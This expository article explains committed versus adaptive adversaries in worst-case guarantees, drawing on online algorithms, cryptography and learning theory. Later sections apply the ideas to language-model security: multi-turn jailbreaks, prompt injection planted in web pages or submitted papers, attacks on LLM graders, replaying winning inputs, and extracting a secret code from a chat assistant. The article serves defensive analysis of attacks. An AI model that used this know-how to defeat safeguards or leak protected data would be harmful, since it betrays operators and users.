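# Committed and adaptive adversaries in worst-case guarantees for sequential systems

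## What a worst-case guarantee says about a system that responds in turns

A worst-case guarantee is a bound on how badly a system can do, whatever inputs it receives. People want such bounds when they cannot predict the inputs, or when someone may pick them to cause trouble. For a program that takes its whole input at once, the guarantee simply means that the bound holds for every possible input. Its meaning is less clear for a system that answers each input before the next arrives, such as a cache serving requests for memory pages or a language model in a conversation. Whoever supplies the inputs can wait for each answer before choosing what to send next, and a bound that holds for every list of inputs fixed in advance may not hold against that person.

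Theorists therefore distinguish two kinds of adversary. A *committed adversary*, also called oblivious, static, non-adaptive or open-loop, sends inputs that do not depend on the system's responses during the run, so they could all be fixed before it starts. An *adaptive adversary*, also called interactive or closed-loop, may choose each input after seeing the responses so far. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) gives the standard definitions for online algorithms, which must answer each request without knowing the later ones.

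The term "adversary" does not imply that anyone is malicious. *Dynamic Algorithms Against an Adaptive Adversary* (Beimel, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) describes a large system in which an algorithm analyses data from one part and answers queries from another. A feedback loop that the designers overlooked connects the two parts. The algorithm's later inputs then depend on its earlier outputs, and through them on its own random choices. Classical analyses usually assume there is no such dependence, because it would make the proofs much harder. A reader of a guarantee for an interactive algorithm should therefore check which kind of adversary the proof assumes.

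### The system, its transcript and its failures

A *sequential system* receives an input x_1 and returns a response y_1, then receives x_2 and returns y_2, and so on up to some last turn T. *Indistinguishability of Random Systems* (Maurer, 2002), a paper on security proofs in cryptography, models such a system as an automaton. At each turn, the automaton combines the new input with its internal state and some internal randomness to produce a response and a new state. The state allows an early exchange to affect a later response. The internal randomness is whatever the system chooses at random, such as a secret key at the start of the run or the page that a cache discards.

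To an outside observer, who sees only inputs and responses, a system amounts to a table of probabilities. For each turn t, the table gives the probability of every possible response y_t, given the inputs x_1 to x_t and the earlier responses y_1 to y_{t−1}. Maurer treats two automata with the same table as the same random system, even if they work differently inside.

The *transcript* is the ordered record of one run, (x_1, y_1, …, x_T, y_T). *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025), a paper about an analyst who puts a series of queries to a mechanism, also defines the *prefix* of a transcript as the part before the current turn. An adaptive adversary knows the prefix when choosing x_t, but a committed adversary does not.

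Finally, the *failure event*, F, is the outcome that the guarantee is supposed to make rare. For a hash function, F might be that two different inputs produce the same output. Maurer considers only conditions that stay broken once they break, which makes "the system has failed by turn T" a well-defined statement. *Understanding Adaptivity* (Jetchev, Özen and Stam, 2012) points out that some failures are visible in the transcript, such as two equal outputs, while others occur inside the system, so the observer knows only the probability that something went wrong. The definitions below work for both.

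### The committed value and the adaptive value

A worst-case guarantee has the form "for every attacker in class K, the probability of F within T turns is at most ε", where the probability is taken over the system's random draws. "Worst case" refers to the inputs, not the random draws, so a system with a 10% guarantee may still fail on any given run.

A worst-case guarantee includes the class K of adversaries it covers. *Efficient Randomized Test-And-Set Implementations* (2019), a paper on coordination between processes, defines an adversary model as a rule that assigns a family of adversaries to each algorithm. An algorithm has a property against the model when it has the property against every member of its family. Replacing one family with another therefore requires proving a new theorem, even if both theorems use the phrase "in the worst case".

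The difference between adaptive and weaker adversaries can be large. In the consensus problem, n processes must agree on a value while an adversary decides which of them moves next. According to *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), an adaptive adversary can force any randomized consensus protocol to take on the order of n² steps in total, whereas weaker adversaries often allow much faster protocols. A worst-case running time for consensus is therefore well defined only when the adversary is specified.

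For a given system S, failure event F and number of turns T, two numbers capture the two classes. The *committed value* is

V_C = sup over all sequences (x_1, …, x_T) of Pr[ F when S receives x_1, …, x_T ].

Here Pr is the probability over the internal randomness of S, and "sup" (supremum) is the least upper bound, which is the largest value when one exists. A largest value always exists when there are finitely many possible inputs and a fixed number of turns.

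For the adaptive value one needs strategies instead of sequences. A strategy σ is a list of rules σ_1, …, σ_T, where σ_t takes the prefix (x_1, y_1, …, x_{t−1}, y_{t−1}) and returns the next input x_t. The first rule has an empty prefix to work with, so it just names an input. The *adaptive value* is

V_A = sup over all strategies σ of Pr[ F when σ chooses the inputs to S ].

Maurer writes μ for V_C (fixed sequences) and ν for V_A (adaptive strategies). A guarantee against committed adversaries means that V_C ≤ ε, and a guarantee against adaptive ones means that V_A ≤ ε.

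The committed value can never exceed the adaptive value. Any fixed sequence can be treated as a strategy that plays x_t at turn t regardless of the prefix, and the system fails against that strategy with the same probability as against the sequence. The probabilities over which V_A takes its supremum therefore include all those used for V_C, so V_C ≤ V_A. The test-and-set paper defines an oblivious adversary as a function of the past that depends only on the past's length, which makes the same inclusion part of the definition.

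A committed attacker may also choose its sequence at random. Its success rate is then an average of the success rates of fixed sequences, so it cannot exceed the highest of those rates. V_C therefore already covers this case, and by the same reasoning V_A covers randomized adaptive strategies.

A proof that V_A ≤ ε therefore also establishes V_C ≤ ε, but the converse does not hold. A single fixed sequence that makes the system fail with probability above ε refutes both guarantees. A reactive strategy that does so refutes only the guarantee against adaptive adversaries, and the guarantee against committed adversaries may still hold.

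### The random digit

The smallest useful example has two turns. In turn 1 the system ignores its input and prints a digit y_1, drawn uniformly from 0 to 9. In turn 2 it reads the input x_2 and fails if x_2 equals y_1.

The committed adversary's first input makes no difference. If the second input is 7, the system fails exactly when its digit is also 7, which happens with probability 1/10. The same holds for any other digit, and an input that is not a digit never causes a failure. The best fixed sequence therefore gives V_C = 10%.

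The adaptive adversary reads the printed digit and sends it back. In symbols, σ_2(x_1, y_1) = y_1. The system fails in every run, so V_A = 100%.

The claim "this system fails at most 10% of the time in the worst case" is true if the worst case covers committed adversaries but false if it covers adaptive ones. The system, including the probability of each digit, is the same in both cases.

What differs is the order of two operations. Write [x_2 = y_1] for a quantity that is 1 if the two digits match and 0 if they do not. Then

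V_C = max over x_2 of the average over y_1 of [x_2 = y_1] = 1/10,

V_A = average over y_1 of the max over x_2 of [x_2 = y_1] = 1.

The committed adversary must choose one x_2 that does well on average over the ten digits, while the adaptive adversary can choose a different x_2 for each digit before averaging. In a longer run with finitely many inputs and responses, V_A alternates between maximizing and averaging at every turn (maximize over x_1, average over y_1, maximize over x_2, average over y_2, and so on), while V_C does all the maximizing before any averaging.

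This also shows that timing matters as well as information. If the system asked for x_2 before it drew its digit, the adaptive adversary would have nothing to react to, and V_A would drop to 10%. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a coin in place of the digit. An adaptive adversary can force a match if the coin is flipped first, but the chance of a match is 1/2 if the adversary has to move first. The two programs are equivalent for a committed adversary.

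Replaying the inputs from a winning session does not preserve the adaptive adversary's advantage. Suppose the adversary wins a session in which the digit was 7, then sends the same inputs to a new session. The system draws a new digit, which is 7 one time in ten.

The structure of this example also appears in ordinary algorithms. Chen and colleagues analyse a cache that holds one of two memory pages and, after every miss, picks at random which page to keep. The cache fails if all n requests miss. Against a committed adversary, this happens with probability 1/2^n, or about one in a thousand for ten requests. An adversary who can see which page the cache holds can request the other one every time, so the cache is certain to fail.

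Beimel and colleagues give a version with a much larger alphabet. An adversary adds n-bit strings to a list of excluded strings, and after each addition the algorithm must output a string that is not on the list. The list always has fewer than 2^(n/2) strings. One simple solution is to pick a random string at the start and output it every time. If the adversary fixed the whole list in advance, the chance that the chosen string is on it is below 2^(−n/2), which for n = 100 is less than one in 10^15. An adaptive adversary sees the first output and adds it to the list, which makes the second output wrong.

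In other systems, reacting helps only somewhat. Jetchev and colleagues give the case of an attacker looking for a fixed point of a random permutation, an element that the permutation leaves in place. For example, three shuffled cards, numbered 1 to 3, lie face down in places 1 to 3. The attacker turns over two cards and wins if either lies in the place with its own number. An attacker who commits to two places wins in three of the six possible orders, so V_C = 1/2. An adaptive attacker first turns over the card in place 1. If it is card 2, then card 2 cannot be in place 2, so the attacker tries place 3 next. If it is card 3, the attacker tries place 2. This strategy wins in four of the six orders, so V_A = 2/3.

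### Knowing the design and seeing the draws

The committed adversary, also called "oblivious", may have the system's complete source code despite that name. In Ben-David and colleagues' definition, it builds its request sequence "based only on the description of the online algorithm", before any moves take place. Albers (2003) likewise writes in the survey *Online algorithms* that the adversary always knows the algorithm's description, and that the crucial question is whether it also sees the outcomes of earlier random choices. In Vaze's (2024) textbook *Online Algorithms*, the committed adversary knows the probability distribution from which the algorithm draws, but not the draws themselves. In the digit example, both attackers know that the digit is uniform and that a match causes failure, but only the adaptive one knows that today's digit is 7.

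Publishing a system's design does not weaken a guarantee against committed adversaries, but publishing its random draws can. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (Aspnes, 2020) discusses a search tree that uses random choices to keep searches fast. The bound on search time holds for any series of operations fixed in advance, but it fails once the operations can react to those choices.

An adversary who knows a program's design can sometimes make it fail every time without observing anything it does. Chen and colleagues construct a program that first tosses a coin in secret, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. On heads, the next input counts; on tails, the program uses that input for something irrelevant and the following input counts instead. The program fails if the input that counts equals the coin. The fixed sequence 1, 0 always makes it fail, because the program's control flow selects the 1 on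 heads and the 0 on tails. V_C is therefore 100% even though the adversary has seen nothing, so a designer cannot assume that hiding the coin limits the attacker to guessing.

If the system makes no random draws, the attacker can work out its every response from the design, so the worst-case values against committed and adaptive adversaries coincide, as Ben-David and colleagues observe. A designer adds randomness to gain an advantage over a committed adversary, and that advantage may depend on the adversary staying committed. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026), for example, studies algorithms that must produce strings of an unknown language while an opponent announces the language's strings one by one. A randomized algorithm can reach a density (roughly, the share of the language that it covers) of 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, and no randomized algorithm can guarantee more. Both results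 explicitly assume that the opponent fixed the order of announcements beforehand, since an opponent who could react to each random choice would pick the best reply to it.

Which adversary is realistic depends on where the system will run. Chen and colleagues call the adaptive model unrealistically strong. They have in mind schedulers that look at system-level metadata and never at a program's random state. Beimel and colleagues find the committed model unreasonable for many interactive settings, because outputs there affect later inputs. These judgements are compatible because they concern different deployments. Many real attackers fall between the two models, seeing only some of the responses or seeing them late.

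## Specifying what the attacker sees before each move

A guarantee against one of these intermediate attackers needs a fuller description than "committed" or "adaptive". The description has to include what the attacker knows about the system's design, what it observes during the run, when each of its inputs becomes final, and the benchmark for the system's performance.

The specification also needs to list the permitted inputs, separately from timing. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) separates the two for attackers who corrupt a data sample. It defines an attacker by which corruptions are allowed and by whether they may depend on the sample that was drawn. An attacker who can only add data points, or only delete them, may therefore be either committed or adaptive.

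### Knowledge, observation and timing

Knowledge of the design includes anything the attacker could learn before the run, such as source code or the wording of a model's instructions. Random draws made during the run fall under observation instead.

*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* ranks the adversaries used for processes sharing memory by how much they can see. The strongest sees everything that has happened, including coin flips that a process has not yet revealed, but not future flips. The oblivious adversary sees nothing. Between these two, a content-oblivious adversary cannot see the values stored in memory, while a location-oblivious adversary can see them but cannot tell which memory register a pending operation will touch.

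The strongest of these attackers sees more than the previous section's adaptive adversary, who sees only the system's responses. If the system in the digit example kept its digit in memory instead of printing it, an attacker who saw only responses would win 10% of the time, but one who could read the memory would always win.

One way to define a partial view is to treat two partial runs as equivalent if the attacker cannot tell them apart, and to require the attacker to make the same next move in both. For example, suppose someone attacking a chat assistant learns only whether each message was refused. All conversations with the same pattern of refusals are then equivalent, whatever the replies contained. According to the lecture notes, such intermediate classes usually arise because someone proves a result for the oblivious adversary and then looks for the strongest adversary for which the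 proof still holds. A class chosen that way may not match any real attacker.

An observation can help an attacker choose an input only if it arrives before that input becomes final. An attacker who submits twenty messages as a batch is committed, even if they later read all twenty replies. If replies arrive three turns late, the attacker can still react, but only to replies that are at least three turns old.

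### Forged votes and flipped votes

Small differences in what an attacker observes can invalidate a guarantee. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) studies public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. For each claim that one model beats another, the paper gives a number and states that the claim is correct unless attackers corrupted more than that many votes. The probability of a false statement must stay below a chosen level, such as 5%. The paper defines three classes of attacker.

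- A *predictable* attacker decides whether to corrupt a vote, and what to make it, before the genuine vote exists. Adding votes from fake accounts is of this kind.
- A *value-dependent* attacker may also look at a genuine vote and then decide whether to overwrite it, before the next one arrives.
- An *offline* attacker sees the whole sequence of genuine votes, including future ones, before acting. A developer who knows every item of a fixed benchmark is in this position.

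All three attackers are adaptive because they see every number the leaderboard publishes. They differ in what they see of the current and future votes.

The certificate works like the wealth of a gambler who bets on one model. Each vote multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ/2 for a win or 1 − λ/2 for a loss, where λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.2, a forged win multiplies the wealth by 1.1. Turning a genuine loss into a win replaces a factor of 0.9 with 1.1, which multiplies the wealth by 1.22, about as much as two forged wins. A certificate that treats every corrupted vote as a forged win therefore overstates how many flipped votes the claim can withstand.

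Khosravi and Huo prove that the lower charge is valid against predictable attackers but fails against value-dependent ones. Roughly doubling the charge restores the guarantee and, if the bets stay constant, also covers offline attackers. With constant bets, seeing the future doesn't help an attacker, because the best way to use a limited number of replacements is to flip the first losses, which a value-dependent attacker can also do. When Khosravi and Huo replayed real Arena votes with 100 flips, the lower charge produced a certificate for a false ordering in almost every replay, compared with about 1% for the higher charge.

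### The yardstick and the three classic adversaries

A bound on the probability of failure needs no yardstick. Many guarantees for online algorithms do, because they limit the algorithm's cost to c times the adversary's cost of serving the same requests, plus a constant. The number c is the *competitive ratio*. The guarantee must therefore say how the adversary serves its own requests, and Ben-David and colleagues distinguish three cases:

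- The *oblivious* adversary, which fixes its requests in advance, pays the lowest possible cost for the whole sequence.
- The *adaptive online* adversary chooses each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers, but it must serve that request itself at once, before the algorithm answers.
- The *adaptive offline* adversary chooses requests in the same way, waits until the sequence is complete, and then serves it at the lowest possible cost.

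The two adaptive adversaries observe the same things. Each has a list of functions q_0, q_1, q_2, ..., where q_n takes the algorithm's first n answers and returns the next request. The online adversary has a second list of functions that produces its own answers. This second list does not affect the requests, so the algorithm's run and cost are the same either way, and only the adversary's cost changes.

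Ben-David and colleagues construct a game that shows how much the adversary's own penalty matters. The game has ten possible answers, arranged in five pairs of "mates". The algorithm picks an answer, and then the adversary names one of the ten. The algorithm's penalty is 1 if it picked the named answer, 10 if it picked that answer's mate, and 2 otherwise. The adversary must also pick an answer and is penalized by the same rule. Suppose the algorithm picks uniformly at random.

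The oblivious adversary names an answer that it fixed beforehand and picks the same one for itself, at a cost of 1. The algorithm's average cost is 2.7, so the ratio is 2.7. The offline adversary sees the algorithm's answer and names that answer's mate, so the algorithm's cost is 10. The adversary then picks the named answer for itself at a cost of 1, for a ratio of 10. The online adversary also sees the algorithm's answer, but it has already made its own pick. If it always names the mate, the algorithm's cost is still 10, but the adversary's own average cost is 2.7. It gets a higher ratio by naming the algorithm's answer whenever the two picks coincide, and the mate otherwise. The average costs are then 9.1 for the algorithm and 1.8 for the adversary, a ratio of about 5.1.

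Ben-David and colleagues prove that randomness gives the algorithm no advantage against the offline adversary, because a deterministic algorithm can achieve any ratio that a randomized one achieves. Randomness can help a great deal against the oblivious adversary. In paging, for example, it cuts the ratio from the cache size K to the order of log K. A claim about "adaptive adversaries" in this field is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the adversary must serve its own requests online or can serve them offline. Khosravi and Huo use "offline" differently, to mean that the attacker sees future data.

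### Regret when the attacker would have acted differently

Researchers usually judge learning algorithms by a different measure, called *regret*. In each round, a player picks an action and suffers a loss that an adversary has set. Regret is the player's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action. A good algorithm keeps regret *sublinear*, meaning that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that this measure loses much of its meaning once the adversary reacts to the player's actions.

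Let X_t be the player's action in round t, and let f_t be the loss, which may depend on every action so far. For comparison with a constant action y, the two measures are

regret = max over y of E[ Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t) − Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, y) ],

policy regret = E[ Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t) ] − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y).

The second sum in ordinary regret describes a situation that cannot occur, in which the adversary reacts to the actions X_1, X_2 and so on while the player actually plays y. *Policy regret* replaces this sum with what the player would have lost by playing y from the start, with the adversary reacting to y.

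An example based on their proof shows how much ordinary regret and policy regret can differ. A player chooses between actions A and B in each of 101 rounds. The first round has a loss of 0 for either action. If the player opens with A, every later round has a loss of 1 whatever it plays, and if it opens with B, every later round has a loss of 0. A player who chooses its first action by a coin flip loses 50 on average. Its ordinary regret is 0 because, in any given run, A and B have the same loss in each round once the earlier moves are fixed. Its policy regret is 50 because always playing B would have given a total loss of 0.

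A learner can even keep its regret low by causing the adversary to assign high losses. Suppose that whenever the learner plays a certain action, the adversary assigns a loss of 1 to every action in the next round. A learner that keeps repeating this action incurs a loss of 1 in every round after the first, yet its regret stays bounded because all the other actions have the same loss in those rounds. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary.

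No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary, because some opening action always has positive probability and the adversary can impose high losses forever after the learner plays it. Arora and colleagues obtain a guarantee when the adversary remembers only the last m actions. An oblivious adversary has m = 0, and a penalty for switching actions corresponds to m = 1. The learner plays each action for a block of rounds longer than m. After the first m rounds of a block, the adversary remembers only the current action, so the losses are the same as if the learner had always played it. For a choice among k actions, policy regret grows like T^(2/3) over T rounds.

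People can make the same mistake outside learning theory. For example, they might compare two chat assistants by sending the second one the messages an attacker wrote for the first, even though the attacker would have changed those messages for the second.

### What "adaptive" leaves open

In language model security, "adaptive" often means that the attacker designed the attack with the defence in mind. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) uses the word this way when it warns that a low success rate for static attacks shows little until an independent attacker adapts to the defence. Such an attack is *defence-aware*, but it may still be a fixed text. In cryptographic protocols, "adaptive" can also mean that the attacker chooses during the run which participants to take over.

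Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, test attacks on language models that grade submitted work. Some of their attackers know the grading prompt and scoring rules and optimize a phrase against them. Others paste in a standard template without feedback from the grader. A few repeatedly revise their text using the grader's verdicts. In every case the grader finally receives one finished text. Knowing the defence is separate from reacting to responses, and an attacker who knows nothing about a defence can still react to what it sees.

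An attacker is adaptive if a different response would have led to a different next input, even if the attacker wrote its whole plan in advance. For example, an attacker can decide before the conversation starts to claim to be a doctor if the assistant refuses, and otherwise to ask for the dose. This plan is adaptive because the second message depends on the first reply. Arora and colleagues let their adversary prepare every loss function before the first round, which does not weaken it because the functions take the player's actions as inputs.

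An attacker can also be adaptive between sessions and committed within each one. The benchmark in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) follows this pattern. A language model attacks Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 21 scenarios. It has up to 15 attempts and sees the response and score after each, but every attempt opens a new session in which the defending model reads a single input. The attacker has nothing to react to within a session, so the committed and adaptive values for one session are equal.

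Attackers succeeded on the first attempt in 0%, 0% and 1.0% of cases against the three models, and within 15 attempts in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. More attempts would raise the rate even without learning, so Jain and colleagues also ran attackers that could not see their earlier attempts. On three scenarios, attackers that could see them won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers that could not won none of 36. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

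A fixed script could exploit most of the weaknesses the attackers found. When Jain and colleagues took the input lists from 62 successful contests and sent them unchanged to new sessions of the same model, 67% of the trials succeeded. A low success rate on first attempts is therefore weak evidence of a low committed value, because the attacker may not yet have found the right script.

A guarantee for one session extends to many if the sessions share nothing. Suppose every strategy makes a session fail with probability at most 1%. Even if the attacker uses what it learned in earlier sessions, the chance of at least one failure in 15 is at most 1 − 0.99^15, or about 14%. This bound does not hold when sessions share a secret. If the system in the digit example used the same digit every day, the attacker could read it on Monday, send it as a fixed script on Tuesday, and win with certainty.

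A specification should therefore state how many sessions the attacker has and what each side retains between them. The system's memory also affects how often attacks succeed. In another comparison by Jain and colleagues, giving the defending model memory of earlier attempts cut the attacker's successes from 31 of 54 to 17 of 54, with the attacker's prompt unchanged.

### Four deployments

In data poisoning, the system is the learning algorithm, its inputs are data points, and its responses are successive versions of the model. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a static attacker, who corrupts part of the dataset before training, with a dynamic one, who watches training and chooses each new corruption accordingly. The dynamic attacker is a realistic concern when a company keeps updating a model on user feedback. In the paper's formal setup, the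 learner receives the attacker's point with a fixed probability at each step and a genuine point otherwise. The attacker must choose from a permitted set, which can represent the limits imposed by outlier detection, but sees every earlier state of the model. Bose and colleagues assume this full view because they want a worst-case bound and because an attacker can sometimes work out a model's hidden parameters from its predictions.

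The vocabulary differs in statistics. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024), an adaptive adversary sees the drawn sample before corrupting it, while an oblivious one commits to its corruption before the draw. An attacker who reads a finished dataset and poisons it once, before training, is adaptive by this definition but static by Bose and colleagues' definition.

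An attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a submitted paper, hoping that an AI agent will follow them. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, an author's reply to reviewers contains a forged change to a reviewer's score. The attacker finishes the text before the agent reads it, so they are committed within that session, however much they know about the agent. Li and colleagues describe a similar position for someone whose work a model will grade, who controls the submission but cannot change the grader's instructions or see competing answers.

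The attack becomes adaptive across sessions if the author may resubmit after seeing a score. It becomes adaptive within a session if the agent fetches several pages from the attacker's server during one task, since each request may reveal what the agent is doing and the server can tailor the next page accordingly.

In a live conversation, the attacker is adaptive by default because they see each reply before writing the next message. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over several messages, gives the attacker only the text of the replies, with no access to the model's parameters, internal states, safety classifiers or hidden instructions. The attacker can use early messages to set up a context that makes a later request succeed, even if those early messages produce nothing harmful.

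Another choice is whether the attacker learns that it has succeeded, which an ordinary reply may not make obvious. In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, an attacker that saw only outputs was also given a second model to judge whether each attempt had worked, so that it could adjust the next one. This attacker has more information than one that must interpret the replies by itself, so researchers who report a success rate should specify which kind they tested.

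An attacker with a private copy of the model can rehearse on it as often as it likes. If the live system makes no random draws, a fixed script found this way works as well as an attack that adapts during the session. If it does make random draws, the attacker still has to watch the live session to make full use of what it learned in rehearsal.

An adversary with a copy of the algorithm is especially powerful if it can also observe the algorithm's moves live. Arora and colleagues consider EXP3, a standard learning algorithm that assigns each action a probability computed entirely from what it has observed. An adversary that repeats this computation can set each action's loss equal to the probability EXP3 gives it. EXP3 then drifts towards choosing uniformly at random, and its total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas sticking to any one action would have kept the total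 loss sublinear.

The attacker may even be able to predict the random draws, for instance by knowing the seed of the random number generator. A guarantee against adaptive adversaries does not cover this case, because such an attacker can do better than any adaptive adversary. In the version of the digit example where the attacker moves first, an adaptive adversary wins 10% of the time, while an attacker who knows the seed always wins.

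A copy of a different model helps an attacker much less than a copy of the target. When Jain and colleagues tried winning input lists on models other than the ones the lists had beaten, 12% of the trials succeeded, compared with 67% on the original model. Lists that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but lists that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

### A specification for a live conversation

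The template below describes a hypothetical chat assistant that must keep a referral code secret. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | An assistant with written instructions and a code that it draws at random for each session. It remembers the current conversation and nothing from earlier ones. |
| Failure | The code appears in a reply to any of the first 20 messages. |
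| Permitted inputs | Text messages of up to 2,000 characters. |
| Knowledge of the design | The model's name and its full instructions, except for the code. |
| Observed before each message | The text of all earlier replies in the session. No verdicts and no internal states. |
| When an input becomes final | On sending. The attacker may wait for each reply before writing the next message. |
| Sessions | Any number of practice sessions, each with its own code, followed by one session that counts. |
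| Yardstick | None. The bound applies directly to the probability of failure. |
| Guarantee | For every attacker that fits this description, the probability of failure in the session that counts is at most 1%. |

In the guarantee for a committed attacker, the entry for what the attacker observes becomes "nothing from the session that counts". The attacker may still learn from the practice sessions, but it must choose all 20 messages before the last session begins.

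## Checking whether committed and adaptive attackers are equally strong

In some systems, an attacker gains nothing from seeing the responses, because the best fixed sequence of inputs does as well as any strategy that reacts to them. A bound proved against committed adversaries then also holds against adaptive ones.

Committed and adaptive attackers are equally strong if the inputs determine the responses, if earlier responses don't affect the chance of failure, or if the attacker learns only whether the system has failed. None of these conditions is necessary, and some fields have others. In robust control, for example, one such condition is rectangular uncertainty, which lets the adversary choose separately in each state.

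### When the inputs determine the responses

Suppose a system always gives the same responses to the same inputs. An adaptive attacker's strategy fixes the first input, x_1. That input determines the response y_1, and the strategy's rule for turn 2 determines x_2 from y_1. Continuing to turn T produces a single sequence x_1, …, x_T, which the attacker sends in every run. A committed attacker who sends that sequence makes the system fail with the same probability. This is true of every adaptive strategy, so V_A = V_C.

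If a chess program always plays the same move in the same position, anyone who has beaten it once can win again by repeating their moves.

The argument requires predictable responses, but the failure itself may be random. For example, a mail server might answer every message with the same receipt and then pass the message through a spam filter that makes some random choices. The failure is a fraudulent message reaching an employee. The sender sees only the receipts, so reacting to them doesn't help, and V_A = V_C. This shared value may be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

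In practice, this condition often fails because the designers overlooked some randomness. A program's responses may depend on the time of day, on other users' requests or on a key drawn at the start of the session. Language models usually sample their replies at random. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most probable next word, the same prompt can produce different replies.

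### When earlier responses do not affect the chance of failure

Random responses don't help an adaptive attacker if they contain no information about how to cause a failure. Maurer turned this idea into a theorem. Let h_t be the probability that the system fails at turn t, given that it has not failed before. In general, h_t may depend on the inputs x_1, …, x_t and the earlier responses y_1, …, y_{t−1}, but Maurer's theorem assumes that it depends only on the inputs.

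The proof looks at the probability that the system gets through all T turns without failing. For a fixed sequence, this is

(1 − h_1(x_1)) × (1 − h_2(x_1, x_2)) × … × (1 − h_T(x_1, …, x_T)).

An adaptive strategy may send different sequences in different runs. The system's probability of surviving it is a weighted average of products like this one, where the weights come from the probabilities of the responses. An average can't be lower than its smallest term. The smallest possible product is 1 − V_C, which belongs to the best fixed sequence, so no strategy can make the system fail with probability above V_C. (The weights are undefined if some input makes failure certain, but then a fixed sequence wins every time and V_C = V_A = 1.)

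The birthday problem is an example. A system gives each new name a random day of the year, prints the day, and fails when two different names get the same one. After t − 1 names without a match, t − 1 of the 365 days are taken, so the next new name causes a failure with probability (t − 1)/365, whichever days those are. An attacker who reads each printed day before choosing the next name therefore does no better than one who submits a list in advance. With 23 names, both succeed 50.7% of the time.

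Maurer uses the theorem to simplify security proofs in cryptography, including one for CBC-MAC, which computes a short authentication tag for a message by passing the message block by block through a secret function. In the idealized version, the function is completely random, and a failure occurs when two of its inputs accidentally collide. As long as there is no collision, the tags are uniformly random whatever the messages were, so seeing them doesn't help an attacker choose later messages, and Maurer needs to consider only lists of messages fixed in advance. For n blocks of l bits each, the probability of a collision is at most n²/2^(l+1). With about a trillion 128-bit blocks, that is roughly 2 in 10^15.

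The card game described earlier, in which the attacker looks for a card whose number matches its place, violates the condition. Suppose the attacker has turned over the card in place 1 without a match and plans to try place 2. The chance of a match there is 0 if the first card was 2, and 1/2 if it was 3. The chance of failure at turn 2 therefore depends on the response at turn 1, and an adaptive attacker can exploit this.

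Even specialists have overlooked this condition. According to Jetchev and colleagues, Maurer stated the theorem without a proof, and the only published proof, by Krzysztof Pietrzak, was of a version that omitted the condition. Pietrzak's version required only that the system behave like some ordinary random system as long as it has not failed. The card game meets that requirement, yet adaptive attackers do better in it than committed ones. The proof failed at a single step, which treated the chance of survival as independent of earlier responses. Jetchev and colleagues gave a correct proof and checked the cases they knew of where the faulty version had been used. They found no security claim that was false as a result, because the missing condition held each time.

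A conversation with a language model will rarely meet the condition, because the model reads its own earlier replies along with each new message. An assistant that has already given half of a forbidden answer may be more likely to give the rest than one that refused, even if the user's messages were identical.

### When the attacker learns only whether the system has failed

Suppose a keypad shows a red light after a wrong PIN and opens after the right one, and a thief has three tries. The thief makes a second guess only after seeing one red light and a third only after seeing two, so an adaptive strategy has only one possible second guess and one possible third guess. A fixed script of the strategy's three guesses therefore opens the door exactly as often as the strategy does.

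The same argument works for any system that reports only "failed" or "not yet", if the run ends at the first failure. Every report during the run is "not yet", so the strategy has only one branch that continues, and V_A = V_C. This holds however the system works inside, even if it has memory and secrets and each wrong guess changes the chances of the next. If the four-digit PIN is uniformly random, both attackers succeed with probability 3/10,000. If people prefer certain PINs, both attackers try the three most popular.

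A small amount of extra feedback can make an adaptive attacker stronger than a committed one. If the keypad turned red at the first wrong digit, a thief with unlimited tries could find a four-digit PIN one digit at a time, in at most 40 tries instead of up to 10,000. The time a system takes to answer can leak the same kind of information.

The condition can also fail when the attacker learns something from an event that doesn't end the run, as can happen in message authentication. A sender attaches a tag, computed with a secret key, to each message, and the receiver accepts or rejects each message-tag pair. An attacker who has seen some genuine pairs tries to forge another. *The Power of Verification Queries in Message Authentication and Authenticated Encryption* (Bellare, Goldreich and Mityagin, 2004) shows that a scheme secure against one forgery attempt may be insecure against many.

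The usual definition counts only a valid tag on a new message as a forgery. An attacker may therefore submit an old message with an altered tag. If the receiver accepts it, the attacker has not won, but the acceptance may reveal something about the key, and the attack continues. Bellare and colleagues prove that the equivalence does hold under strong unforgeability, a stricter definition that also counts a new tag on an old message as a forgery. Every informative acceptance is then a forgery that ends the run, and the attacker could have predicted the rejections before it. Bellare and colleagues use this result to show that several popular schemes, including HMAC, are still secure.

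### Independent attempts

Many attacks consist of a series of separate attempts. Suppose that attempt i succeeds with probability p_i regardless of the others, and that the system fails if any attempt succeeds. Earlier responses then have no effect on the chance of failure, even if the attacker can read them in full. If the attacker sees only whether each attempt worked, the keypad argument applies too. All n attempts come to nothing with probability (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n), so

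V_C = V_A = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i).

For example, if the options have success chances of 10%, 20% and 50%, both attackers succeed with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 64%. If there are more options than turns, both choose the options with the highest chances.

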